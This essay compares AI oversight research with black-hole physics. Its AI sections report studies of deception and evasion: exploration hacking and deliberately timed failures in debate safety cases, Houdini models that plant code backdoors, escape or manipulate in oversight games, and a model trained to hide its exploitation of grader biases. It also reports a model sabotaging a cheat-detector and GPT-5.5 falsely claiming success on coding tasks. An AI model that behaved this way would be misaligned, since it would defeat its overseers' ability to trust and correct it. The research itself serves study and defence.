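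Most of this theory assumes that training would find the winning strategies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and have to work it out from one verdict at a time. The researchers found cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

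They also found that the judge's errors can multiply the number of mistakes made in learning. In ordinary learning of this kind, 100 wrong verdicts need not cause many more than 100 extra mistakes. In debate, some problems that take *d* mistakes to learn with a perfect judge take a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge errs *k* times. This matters because human judges will make mistakes, and because Lechner and colleagues expect an AI system's main advantage to be what it has learned about the world, more than its raw computing power.

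### Turning a theorem into a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made debate the first focus of its alignment programme in 2025. It aims to prove that a training process will produce a system with a stated property if the process gets enough resources, such as training time and good human data. The institute calls such proofs asymptotic guarantees. Each would form one part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

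Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would have to establish. Their imaginary system does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, produces a paper, and then the developers reset everything. The developers would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
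- A system that plays this way gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
- The error rate stays low during use, because debate and training continue.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Each claim depends on further assumptions. The first fails if a debater deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out this behavior, called exploration hacking. The second requires stable arguments, judges without systematic biases, and truths that can be argued for step by step, which may not be possible for a researcher's hunches about which experiment to try. The fourth holds only where a few mistakes cannot do much damage. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*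 (2026) tests one narrow prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in conventional safety engineering, make a broader objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*: AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished system. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and engineers normally build them up from the start of a design. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the evidence. The objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most AI safety cases, because the sketch's main argument is about training, but it still covers little of the earlier design choices.

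### One failure in ten thousand

Even a complete proof would usually leave a small error rate. Suppose a system gives a wrong or harmful answer once in 10,000 decisions, or 100 times in a million. If these failures occur at random, most will be harmless. If sabotaging a research project takes bad decisions at five particular points, the chance that random, independent failures fall on all five is one in 10²⁰. But a system that can choose when to fail could sabotage the project with just five of its 100 failures. The UK AI Security Institute therefore treats failures under the system's control as the worst case, although standard learning theory assumes that failures occur at random.

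Resetting the system often, as in the safety case sketch, limits the damage but does not remove the problem. Suppose the million decisions are split into 100 runs of 10,000, with an average of one failure per run. If failures are independent, only about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a system could behave perfectly in 80 runs and fail five times in each of the other 20, with the same error rate of one in 10,000. Copies of the system in different runs could do this without communicating if each responded to the same feature of its task. To rule this out, developers need a limit on failures within each run or a reason to think that failures do not cluster.

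The judge's mistakes cause a similar problem, because a debater may learn to seek out the questions that people get wrong. One suggestion from the discussion of the UK AI Security Institute's agenda is to assume that people are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would check whether errors on that share could have reversed the result and, if so, report the result as uncertain.

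### How much is enough

An asymptotic guarantee may not specify how many resources are enough. Limits in physics often come with this information. For instance, the series for momentum in special relativity gives the size of the correction to Newton's formula at any speed. The October 2026 protocol comes closer, since ρ and *d* determine how many repetitions are enough. Nobody has a comparable figure for the training that is supposed to produce the debaters.

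According to Resolution, a non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Its researchers do not expect to prove one for neural networks, and hope instead to prove guarantees under simplified assumptions about training, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight works for an AI system with superhuman heuristics. The October protocol does not change this, because the honest debater in its theorem already knows the answers and how to break them down.

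The negative results apply to real systems more easily than the positive ones. Li and colleagues proved their limit for a judge with an honest assistant and a full view of the argument. A real judge would have less help, so could not do better just by asking people more questions. If an AI system defends a plan with hundreds of subclaims that must all be true, debate offers no efficient way to check it, and its developers should ask for an argument that depends less on every subclaim being true.

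## Toy models and laboratory analogues of black holes

Unbounded analysis simplifies a problem by lifting the limits on resources, whereas physicists who study black holes more often simplify the object. They may build a toy model, a simplified system that keeps the feature under study and can be solved completely on paper. They may also run an analogue experiment on an accessible system that obeys equations like those assumed for a black hole. Toy models have helped most with whether an evaporating black hole destroys information, which is a question of consistency. Analogue experiments concern the more basic question of whether black holes radiate at all.

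### The information problem

Hawking's calculation implies that an isolated black hole slowly loses mass and eventually disappears. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, this would take about 10⁶⁷ years. The radiation depends only on the hole's mass, charge and spin, so two holes that formed from different things but have the same three values would leave the same radiation. This contradicts quantum theory, in which an isolated system evolves reversibly, so different starting states always lead to different final states. If someone burns one of two books, for example, the exact state of the smoke, ash and light still depends on which book it was.

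Physicists make the conflict precise with fine-grained entropy, which measures how uncertain a system's quantum state remains even for someone who can make any measurement on it. A system in one definite quantum state has zero fine-grained entropy, and reversible evolution keeps it at zero. Part of the system can still have positive entropy if it is entangled with the rest. For example, two particles can be in a definite joint state in which their spins are always opposite, while each spin alone is equally likely to be up or down. The pair has zero entropy, and each particle has an entropy of ln 2, or one bit.

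Each particle of Hawking radiation is entangled with a partner inside the hole, so the entropy of the radiation rises with every particle that escapes. As the hole shrinks, its Bekenstein-Hawking entropy falls, because it is proportional to the area of the horizon. If that entropy counts all the states the hole can be in, it also limits how much entanglement the hole can have with anything else. *Quantum Information in Holographic Duality* (2021) presents the information problem as the crossing of the rising and falling entropy curves. They cross roughly halfway through the evaporation, and from then on Hawking's calculation gives the radiation more entropy than this limit allows.

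In 1993 Don Page calculated how the entropy of a black hole's radiation would change if evaporation were reversible. His model leaves out gravity and represents the hole and its radiation as a fixed number of bits in a typical quantum state. The bits move from the hole to the radiation one at a time. With ten bits in total, the radiation has an entropy of almost exactly one bit after the first step and two after the second. The entropy peaks at a little over four bits when five have moved, and returns to zero when all ten have. This rise and fall is called the Page curve, and the turning point is the Page time.

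A large black hole is still large at its Page time, so Hawking's approximations should still work near its horizon, and it is hard to blame the conflict on unknown physics at the Planck scale. Some relativists, including William Unruh and Robert Wald, don't accept that there is a conflict. They think the information is lost because whatever falls in ends at the centre of the hole. Bergamaschi (2024) explains in *On the nature of the black hole information problem* that this conclusion also depends on the premise that nothing at the Planck scale changes the standard picture of evaporation.

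### Gravity with one dimension of space

For decades nobody could derive the Page curve from a theory of gravity. In 2019 Geoffrey Penington did so, as did Almheiri, Engelhardt and colleagues in *The entropy of bulk quantum fields and the entanglement wedge*. Almheiri's group used Jackiw-Teitelboim gravity, which has one dimension of space and one of time. Einstein's equations don't determine the curvature of spacetime in so few dimensions, so the model adds a field called the dilaton, whose value at the horizon stands in for the horizon's area. The dilaton's equation fixes the curvature at the same negative value everywhere, so the model has no gravitational waves or gravitons and avoids most of the mathematics that makes gravity hard.

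Negative curvature of this kind acts like a box with reflecting walls, so radiation would bounce back into the hole, and the hole would never evaporate. Almheiri and colleagues therefore connected one wall to an outside region that has no gravity and absorbs the radiation.

The calculations led to a new formula for the radiation's entropy, the island rule. In units where ħ, *c* and *k* equal one, it is

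*S* = min [*A*/(4*G*) + *S*₀(radiation + island)].

An island is a region of spacetime, usually most of the black hole's interior, that theorists count together with the radiation. *A* is the area of the island's edge, and *S*₀ is the entropy that Hawking's methods would give. Theorists find the islands for which the total does not change when the edge moves slightly, compare their totals with the total for no island, and take the smallest.

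Suppose that early in the evaporation the radiation has an entropy of 30 by Hawking's methods and the hole's area term is 100. Without an island the formula gives 30. With an island it gives about 100, because the island contains the partners of the escaped particles, and particles and partners together have almost no entropy. The entropy is the smaller number, 30. Later, Hawking's methods give 80 and the area term has shrunk to 60, so the island gives the smaller number and the entropy is 60. From then on the entropy falls with the area of the hole, which is the second half of the Page curve.

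*Replica Wormholes and the Entropy of Hawking Radiation* (2019) derives the rule by imagining several identical copies of the black hole. With two copies, one can calculate the purity of the radiation, which is 1 for a definite quantum state and 1/*N* for an even mixture of *N* states. Quantum gravity calculations of this type add up contributions from every spacetime that fits the conditions at the edges. In some of these spacetimes the interiors of the two copies are joined, and physicists call them replica wormholes. In the simplest models the sum comes to roughly

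purity ≈ e^(−*S*₀) + e^(−*A*/4*G*),

where *S*₀ is now the entropy of the radiation alone. The first term comes from separate copies and the second from the wormhole. In the early example e⁻³⁰ is far larger than e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the wormhole is negligible. In the later one e⁻⁶⁰ is far larger than e⁻⁸⁰, and the wormhole provides almost the whole answer.

*The black hole information puzzle and the quantum de Finetti theorem* (2021) points out that wormholes have no place in Hawking's way of calculating the entropy, because it uses no copies. The new calculation therefore gives a different answer without identifying the faulty step in the old one. It also gives the entropy of the radiation but not its state, so nobody can use it to work out how a particular book thrown into the hole would affect the particles that come out. Antonini, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An apologia for islands*, explain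 why the entropy is easier to calculate. The full state consists of exponentially many numbers, each of which would have to be exponentially precise, and the approximations in use are nowhere near good enough.

### Does the result need a massive graviton?

The universe has three dimensions of space, no reflecting walls, and no region where gravity is switched off. The number of dimensions may be the least serious of these differences from the toy models. *Islands in Schwarzschild black holes* (2020) argues that the wormholes come from the method of copies and should appear for any black hole. It also obtains a Page curve for an ordinary non-rotating black hole in four-dimensional spacetime.

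Geng and Karch (2020), in *Massive Islands*, noticed that every reliable calculation of the Page curve in more than two dimensions of space had used gravitons with mass. The gravitons acquire this mass because energy leaking out of the gravitating region into the heat sink breaks a conservation law at the region's edge. Real gravitons are massless, as far as anyone can tell, but when Geng and Karch let the mass go to zero, the islands disappeared.

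There is also an argument for why the mass should matter, based on gravity's version of Gauss's law. An observer can calculate the energy inside a region from the gravitational field far away, and so could detect a change inside an island from elsewhere in the gravitating region. This contradicts the idea that the island is supposed to belong to the radiation, which is a separate system. A massive graviton removes the contradiction because its force falls off exponentially with distance. *Making the Case for Massive Islands* (Geng, 2025) extends the argument to Jackiw-Teitelboim gravity, which has no gravitons. There, contact with the heat sink still produces the mathematical term that would give a graviton its mass.

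Antonini and colleagues have a good explanation for why the islands vanish in the limit that Geng and Karch took. The leak into the heat sink also closes in that limit, so the black hole takes forever to evaporate, the Page time becomes infinite, and no island should appear at any finite time. They also describe islands in settings with massless gravitons and no heat sink, such as when radiation has travelled far from a black hole in otherwise empty space.

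They reply to the argument from Gauss's law that one can specify a place relative to a nearby lump of matter instead of relative to distant observers. A change defined this way can leave the distant gravitational field untouched, to every order of the approximation, provided the surrounding spacetime has no exact symmetries, as is the case for an evaporating black hole. *Entanglement Island versus Massless Gravity* (2022) also recovers an island with massless gravity, though in a model that includes a gravitational term with a negative coefficient.

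After discussions, the two sides agreed on most of the technical points. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words, because Antonini and colleagues count some regions as islands that their opponents do not. The objection therefore looks weaker than it did in 2020. The toy models have shown that a theory of gravity can yield the Page curve with fairly ordinary approximations, which many physicists had thought impossible. Applying this result to real black holes still requires trusting a sum over spacetimes that includes wormholes, and no observation supports that sum. Antonini and colleagues note that someone with many identical black holes and a reliable quantum computer could in principle measure the curve.

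### A waterfall for sound

All of this assumes that black holes radiate, but nobody can detect the radiation against the far warmer microwaves that fill space. Bernal, Cortés-Ortiz and Bermudez (2026), in *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics*, put the total power from a black hole of one solar mass at 9 × 10⁻²⁹ watts, and heavier black holes emit even less.

In 1981 Unruh proposed using a moving fluid as a substitute for a black hole. The fluid behaves like a river that speeds up towards a waterfall. Sound travels through the water at speed *c*ₛ and the water moves at speed *v*, so sound heading upstream advances at only *c*ₛ − *v*. Where the water moves faster than sound, it carries even sound aimed upstream over the edge. The line where *v* = *c*ₛ is a horizon for sound.

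The resemblance is exact in the equations. A pulse of sound moves at *c*ₛ relative to the fluid, so in a short time d*t* it covers a distance d*x* that satisfies

(d*x* − *v* d*t*)² = *c*ₛ² d*t*².

Light near a non-rotating black hole obeys the same equation in suitable coordinates, with *c* in place of *c*ₛ and an inward flow of speed √(2*GM*/*r*) at distance *r* from the centre. The flow reaches the speed of light at the horizon, *r* = 2*GM*/*c*². Delhom and Giacomelli (2025), in *Analogue gravity with Bose-Einstein condensates*, list the conditions under which small sound waves obey the full wave equation for a field in curved spacetime. The fluid must have no viscosity and no local rotation, and its density must depend only on its pressure. The waves must also be much longer than the scale on which the fluid's microscopic structure matters.

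Hawking's argument uses only the behaviour of waves near a horizon, so it applies to the river too. The horizon should emit phonons, the quantum particles of sound, at a temperature

*T* = ħ*g*/(2π*k*),

where *g* is how much *v* − *c*ₛ changes per metre at the horizon. If it changes by 0.3 millimetres per second over a micrometre, *T* is about 0.36 billionths of a kelvin. Ordinary water is far too warm for anyone to notice this.

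Unruh's fluid also helped with a weakness in Hawking's derivation. Waves stretch as they climb away from a horizon, so the further back in time physicists trace them, the shorter they are. Near a black hole of one solar mass, the wavelength shrinks by a factor of *e* for about every 20 microseconds traced back. Radiation that ends up with a wavelength of 50 kilometres would have been shorter than the Planck length less than two milliseconds earlier, and nobody knows whether the equations hold at that scale. This is called the trans-Planckian problem. Physicists do know how a fluid behaves at the corresponding short distances. It consists of atoms, and very short waves travel through it at a different speed from long ones. *Dispersion in Analogue Gravity* (Erkul and Leonhardt, 2025) recounts how Unruh and Ted Jacobson included this effect in the calculation in the 1990s and still found the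 radiation.

### Steinhauer's ultracold atoms

Jeff Steinhauer's group at the Technion in Israel built a sonic black hole from a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. A laser beam holds several thousand rubidium atoms in a thin line. A second laser creates a sharp drop in energy and sweeps along the line at a steady speed. Relative to the drop, the atoms approach more slowly than sound and leave faster than sound, as in the river.

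The phonons are too weak to pick out individually, so the group looks for pairs. A Hawking phonon and its partner leave the horizon at the same time in opposite directions and at known speeds, so their distances from the horizon keep a fixed ratio. The group photographs the density of the gas, which destroys the condensate, and repeats the experiment thousands of times. If pairs are present, small density fluctuations at matching points on the two sides of the horizon should be correlated. Nobody could make this measurement on a real black hole, because one of the two points would be inside the horizon.

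In 2016 Steinhauer reported these correlations, with a roughly thermal spectrum. The high-energy pairs appeared to be entangled, as expected if they came from quantum fluctuations, but the low-energy pairs did not. In 2019 his group reported a cleaner measurement, with a thermal spectrum at about 0.35 billionths of a kelvin, which matched the temperature predicted from the measured flow. In 2021 the group reported that, across 97,000 repetitions of the experiment, the radiation stayed steady for a time after the horizon formed, as Hawking's theory requires.

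Other physicists disputed the earlier results. In 2014 Steinhauer reported self-amplifying radiation between two horizons, but several groups concluded from simulations that the pattern came largely from waves created by the flow itself. Andreas Finke, Piyush Jain and Silke Weinfurtner argued in 2016 that density measurements alone could not show that such excitations were quantum. In 2018 Ulf Leonhardt questioned the statistics behind the 2016 claim of entanglement. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019) noted that nobody had reproduced that result.

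Some of this criticism has since softened. Erkul and Leonhardt include the 2019 measurement, but not the 2016 one, among the experiments that together demonstrate Hawking-like emission. But Delhom and Giacomelli credit a single group, at the Technion, with the first sonic black hole in a condensate and the series of measurements of its radiation. A repetition by an independent group would add more than another run by the same one.

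Experiments in other materials provide some of that independence. Physicists have seen related effects in water tanks and in optical fibres, where an intense pulse of light changes the properties of the glass and forms a moving horizon for other light. In one fibre experiment, changing the effective flow speed by one part in a thousand for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds was enough to produce the effect. Most of these experiments show stimulated emission, in which the experimenters send in a wave and watch the horizon convert it, whereas a real black hole would radiate spontaneously, with nothing sent in. Recent work also goes beyond Hawking radiation. In 2024 Weinfurtner's group reported a giant whirlpool in superfluid helium, in which surface waves behaved in some ways like fields around a rotating black hole.

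### From one system to another

If these measurements are all correct, they show that certain fluids and fibres emit Hawking radiation. Whether they are also evidence about black holes is a question of external validity, which is how far a result applies beyond the system that produced it. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, points out that the same question arises for ordinary experiments. Geophysicists squeeze and heat a speck of iron between two diamonds to learn how the Earth's core conducts heat, and they need an argument that the speck represents the core.

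For black holes, the argument relies on universality, which means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on fine detail. Phase transitions are the standard examples. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference in their densities shrinks as a particular power of the remaining temperature difference. The magnetism of certain magnets shrinks with the same power near the temperature at which it disappears, although magnets and liquids have little in common. If Hawking radiation is universal in this sense, physicists can study it in a cold gas instead of a black hole.

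*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) calculates how analogue experiments could support the claim that black holes radiate. A successful experiment makes it more probable that physics at very short distances does not noticeably affect Hawking radiation, whatever the system. This in turn makes it more probable that the standard equations describe real black holes well enough, in which case black holes radiate.

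Suppose X starts with a probability of 60%, and each success in a new material is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false. One success then raises the probability of X to 74%, three raise it to 91%, and an unlimited number would make X certain. The effect on M depends on how probable M is if X is true and how probable it is if X is false. The table compares three people who all start 58% confident in M but disagree about those two probabilities.

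| Successful materials | M is 90% likely if X is true, 10% if false | 60% if true, 55% if false | 58% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| One | 69% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Three | 83% | 59.6% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 60% | 58% |

Even in the most favourable column, confidence levels off at 90%, because the experiments can at most make X certain, and M could still be false for other reasons. Most of the gain comes from the first three materials. The model also implies that, other things being equal, we learn more from a surprising success than from an expected one. Physicists understand cold atomic gases better than superfluid helium-3, so the same result in helium-3 would raise confidence more.

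Crowther and colleagues object to the step from X to M. They argue that the experiments confirm only that anything the standard equations describe will radiate. The question is whether those equations describe black holes, and anyone who connects X to M has already assumed part of the answer. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. One philosopher thinks that any system organised in the right way is conscious, even the population of China, and another thinks this very unlikely. Observing thousands of conscious people should not change the second philosopher's mind.

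They are right that physicists cannot use laboratory results to choose between the columns of the table. For liquids and magnets, physicists measured the power on both sides and found it equal, but for black holes they can measure only one side. The theoretical case for a strong link is also less secure than it looks. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave general conditions under which short-distance physics does not affect Hawking radiation, and one of them is a preferred state of motion at very short distances. A fluid has such a state because its atoms define a state of rest, but spacetime apparently does not, since searches for violations of Lorentz invariance have found none.

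The charge of circularity goes too far, however. The calculation assumes only that X is relevant to whether black holes radiate, not that they do. The trans-Planckian problem is a reason to doubt Hawking's derivation because short-distance physics might spoil it. If every fluid and fibre had failed to radiate because of its microscopic structure, physicists would reasonably have become less sure that black holes radiate. Since failure would have lowered that probability, success must raise it. The middle column is probably closest to the truth, and the experiments justify a small increase in confidence that soon levels off.

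Universality also limits what Hawking radiation could reveal about quantum gravity. To the extent that a cold gas can stand in for a black hole, the radiation does not depend on what spacetime is made of. Bernal and colleagues show that a rough calculation with Newtonian gravity and one quantum effect gives Hawking's temperature exactly, and they ask how such a robust phenomenon could distinguish between competing theories.

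Astronomers might still detect Hawking radiation directly. Very small black holes may have formed in the early universe, and one with a mass of a billion tonnes would have a temperature of about 10¹¹ kelvin. The Fermi space telescope has looked for gamma rays from such black holes without a confirmed detection. If astronomers found one, physicists could compare its radiation with that of the cold atoms. Crowther and colleagues accept that experiments on sonic black holes could then serve as ordinary experiments on real ones.

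## Experiments on present AI as stand-ins for superhuman systems

Alignment researchers also use substitutes for a system they cannot study directly. They have a weak existing AI model supervise a stronger one, with the weak model standing in for the human supervisor and the strong one for the superintelligence. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how well the supervision worked. These experiments are much easier to repeat than measurements on a cold gas. The hard part, as with sonic black holes, is applying results from the substitute to the real system.

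### A student that beats its teacher

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether people could train a model to do tasks they cannot do well themselves. If a superhuman model wrote a billion lines of complicated code, for example, nobody could reliably grade the code. The researchers hoped for an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weak supervisor's flawed answers and ends up better than the supervisor.

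Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed the same design with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the supervisor and Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, as the student. The models saw science questions with proposed answers and had to decide whether each answer was right, so guessing would score 50%. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the supervisor on correct labels for half of the questions. It then scored 64.7% on a separate test.
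2. Let the supervisor label the other half, mistakes included, and train the student on those labels. The student scored 77.9%.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out what it could have achieved. This ceiling was 93.4%.

The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 46%.

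The student outperformed its teacher even though it was trained only on the teacher's labels. The usual explanation is that the student, the stronger model, had already learned a good deal of science before the experiment, and the labels mainly identified the task. It could also avoid learning many of the teacher's mistakes because they did not form an easily learned pattern.

The effect is uneven, however. On a reading-comprehension test, the same student recovered only 4% of the gap. Burns and colleagues had found that rewarding the student for sticking with its own confident answers can help. With this method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a supervisor at about GPT-2's level. When Lang and colleagues tried it, the share recovered rose to 61% on the science questions but fell to −11% on reading comprehension, meaning the student did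 worse than its supervisor.

Their own method uses a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the classifier predicts that it does, the student keeps its own answer. Otherwise, the student learns from a corrected version of the supervisor's answer. This recovered 65% of the gap on the first test and 15% on the second. But the researchers trained the classifier with correct answers to other tasks, and the supervisors of a superhuman system might not have correct answers to comparably difficult questions.

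A student can also improve a lot while the share of the gap it recovers barely changes. With a better supervisor, which scored 83.8% on the science questions, the student recovered 45% of the gap, almost the same as before, but it scored 88.1% and made about half as many mistakes as before. Nobody could calculate the share for a real superintelligence, because measuring the ceiling requires correct labels.

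### Mistakes that the student learns

Human supervisors of a superintelligence would have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult. A radiologist used to one machine, for example, may misread scans from another. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, imitated this unfamiliarity by training the supervisor on ordinary photographs and then having it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

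Their remedy uses several weak supervisors. The student starts with the examples on which they all agree, and training then adjusts how much weight each supervisor gets. The best supervisor usually got the most weight, although the student had no information about which one was best. On unfamiliar data, the method beat the alternatives by more than 30%. It would probably help less if all the supervisors made the same mistake, because the student would start by learning that mistake.

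Shared mistakes are especially likely when the data contain a spurious correlation, in which a feature often accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals had learned one. In *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), Chenruo Liu, Yijun Dong and Qi Lei studied data in which a minority of cases don't follow the correlation. They found that a student with enough labels always improves on its supervisor if this minority is equally common in the data that trained the supervisor and the data the supervisor labels. The improvement shrinks as the two proportions move apart, and may disappear.

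The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes therefore matters as well as the number. Suppose a supervisor is wrong about 20% of the questions. If the mistakes are scattered at random, right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one for every type of question, and the student can learn the right rule. If the supervisor instead always gets one type of question wrong, as people would with the faked videos in ARC's diamond example, the student never sees a correct label for that type. A weak model's scattered errors may be a poor stand-in for such consistent ones. Burns and colleagues warned of this in 2023, since a superhuman model might find human errors particularly easy to imitate.

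### What the strong model must already know

Weak-to-strong generalisation seems to depend on pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work in a mathematical model where learning a concept means finding one direction in a space of *d* dimensions.

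A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. With 10,000 dimensions, the angle is typically within about a degree of 90°. For sufficiently hard concepts, a model that starts there learns practically nothing in the available training, even with correct labels. Pre-training can move it close enough to the correct direction for weak labels to be useful. Let *x* be the model's distance from the correct direction. Within this region, the pull towards the truth is at least

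*x*(μ*x* − φ),

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the model and φ limits how far the supervisor's mistakes can distort that pull. The expression is positive as long as *x* is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves until it is about that close to the truth, after which the supervisor's bias can stop it. Halving the bias would halve this distance.

For three examples, the proof works only within 0.6° to 6.1° of the correct direction, though in simulations the region extended to about 50°. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of two families of language models, saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions could not outperform their weak supervisors, but the ability to do so appeared abruptly later.

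The usual experiments, in which a weak supervisor labels data for a stronger model, seem easier than the problem they stand for, because they test skills such as science and reading comprehension. Human text is full of both, so the model has seen people answer such questions correctly long before the supervisor labels anything. Burns and colleagues recognised this problem too. A superintelligence might have to learn whether code that no person understands is safe, and pre-training might not have taught it enough about that concept for human labels to help.

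### Guards and Houdinis

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student is not trying to deceive anyone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead studied supervision as a contest in which a weaker model, the Guard, tries to keep a stronger one, the Houdini, under control. The researchers measured how the outcome depends on the two models' abilities.

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. The Guard's chance of winning is

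*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ᵍ)/400)),

where *E*ₕ is the Houdini's rating and *E*ᵍ the Guard's. Equal players each win half the time. A player 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%, or one in eleven.

Each model's general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The researchers also used each model's game results to calculate separate ratings for it as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible.

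A counting game shows why performance levels off. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can always win by bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and then 21. Once a model has found this strategy, being more intelligent doesn't help it play better.

The team then tried four games closer to real supervision. The table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher.

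| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Guard succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues an assigned side of a question | Judges which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | Tries to identify it by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Adds a hidden fault to a program | Tries to spot the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to stop it | 9.4% |

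Debate's results look far better than those of the other games, partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the others. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while debaters gained nothing from greater general ability. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gained more from ability than the Guard did, because stronger models more often wrote a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better.

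### Supervision in stages

These percentages already assume the best number of stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and every stage has to succeed.

Suppose the Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with ability. If the Guard must supervise a system 500 points stronger in a single stage, it is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard in each stage is only 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so the chance of winning both stages is 18%. A third stage would lower this to 16%, because it adds another chance to fail. If the game favours a Houdini of equal ability, a single stage is best.

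Extrapolating from these games to a superintelligence requires several assumptions:

- The straight lines continue beyond the models that the team tested.
- Votes on chatbot answers remain a good measure of general ability.
- The stages are independent, so that one undetected mistake does not make the next more likely.
- A model that loses to its Guard becomes a trustworthy supervisor.

The last assumption goes well beyond the experiments. Finding a fault in a program does not make the model that wrote it honest. The researchers had also instructed the models to deceive, so the models were playing a role. The same AI model narrated every wargame, and in 12% of them the scientist the AI was trying to manipulate was called Dr Anya Sharma. A model's performance against a stock character is weak evidence of how well it could manipulate a real scientist.

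The figures are still a useful warning. In three of the four games, supervision failed more than 85% of the time, in simple settings with existing models. Engels and colleagues contrast this with standards in other industries, such as the American limit of one severe core accident per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor.

### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers can train a flaw into a model instead of telling it to misbehave. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to study disease. One example is the version of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues trained to please graders. Because researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether a method detects or removes it.

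In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in the systems that grade chatbots, including one that said these systems give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to hide this. The model also exploited biases it had only encountered in the documents. Four teams who had not been told what the flaw was tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity, while the fourth team failed with access only to conversations with the model.

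This is good evidence that outside inspectors need more access than a chat window gives, but weaker evidence that they would find a flaw nobody had planted. The teams knew there was something to look for, and the training data included documents about the flaw. A flaw that emerged gradually as training rewarded it might leave no such documents, and might be more deeply connected to the model's abilities and so harder to remove.

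Researchers can reduce this problem by planting less of the flaw themselves. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and when the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheats, it sabotaged the code in about 12% of attempts, although nobody had trained it to do this. The sabotage is closer to a natural flaw than the liking for chocolate, but the researchers had still made it more likely through the information and tasks they gave the model.

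### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of aligning their successors. Each generation would help people study the next, much as in nested oversight. Carlsmith made a cautious case for this in 2025. In his view, an early goal is to build an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that developers should start with research they can check by experiments or formal methods, then use it to improve how they check the rest, such as conceptual arguments that people can evaluate only by thinking about them.

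Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research don't try to sabotage it. Experiments that look easy to check involve many judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and what a result implies about another model. People can be systematically wrong in these judgements, and training AIs on them would produce errors that people tend to miss. Some present models already misreport their work. When its developers tested GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

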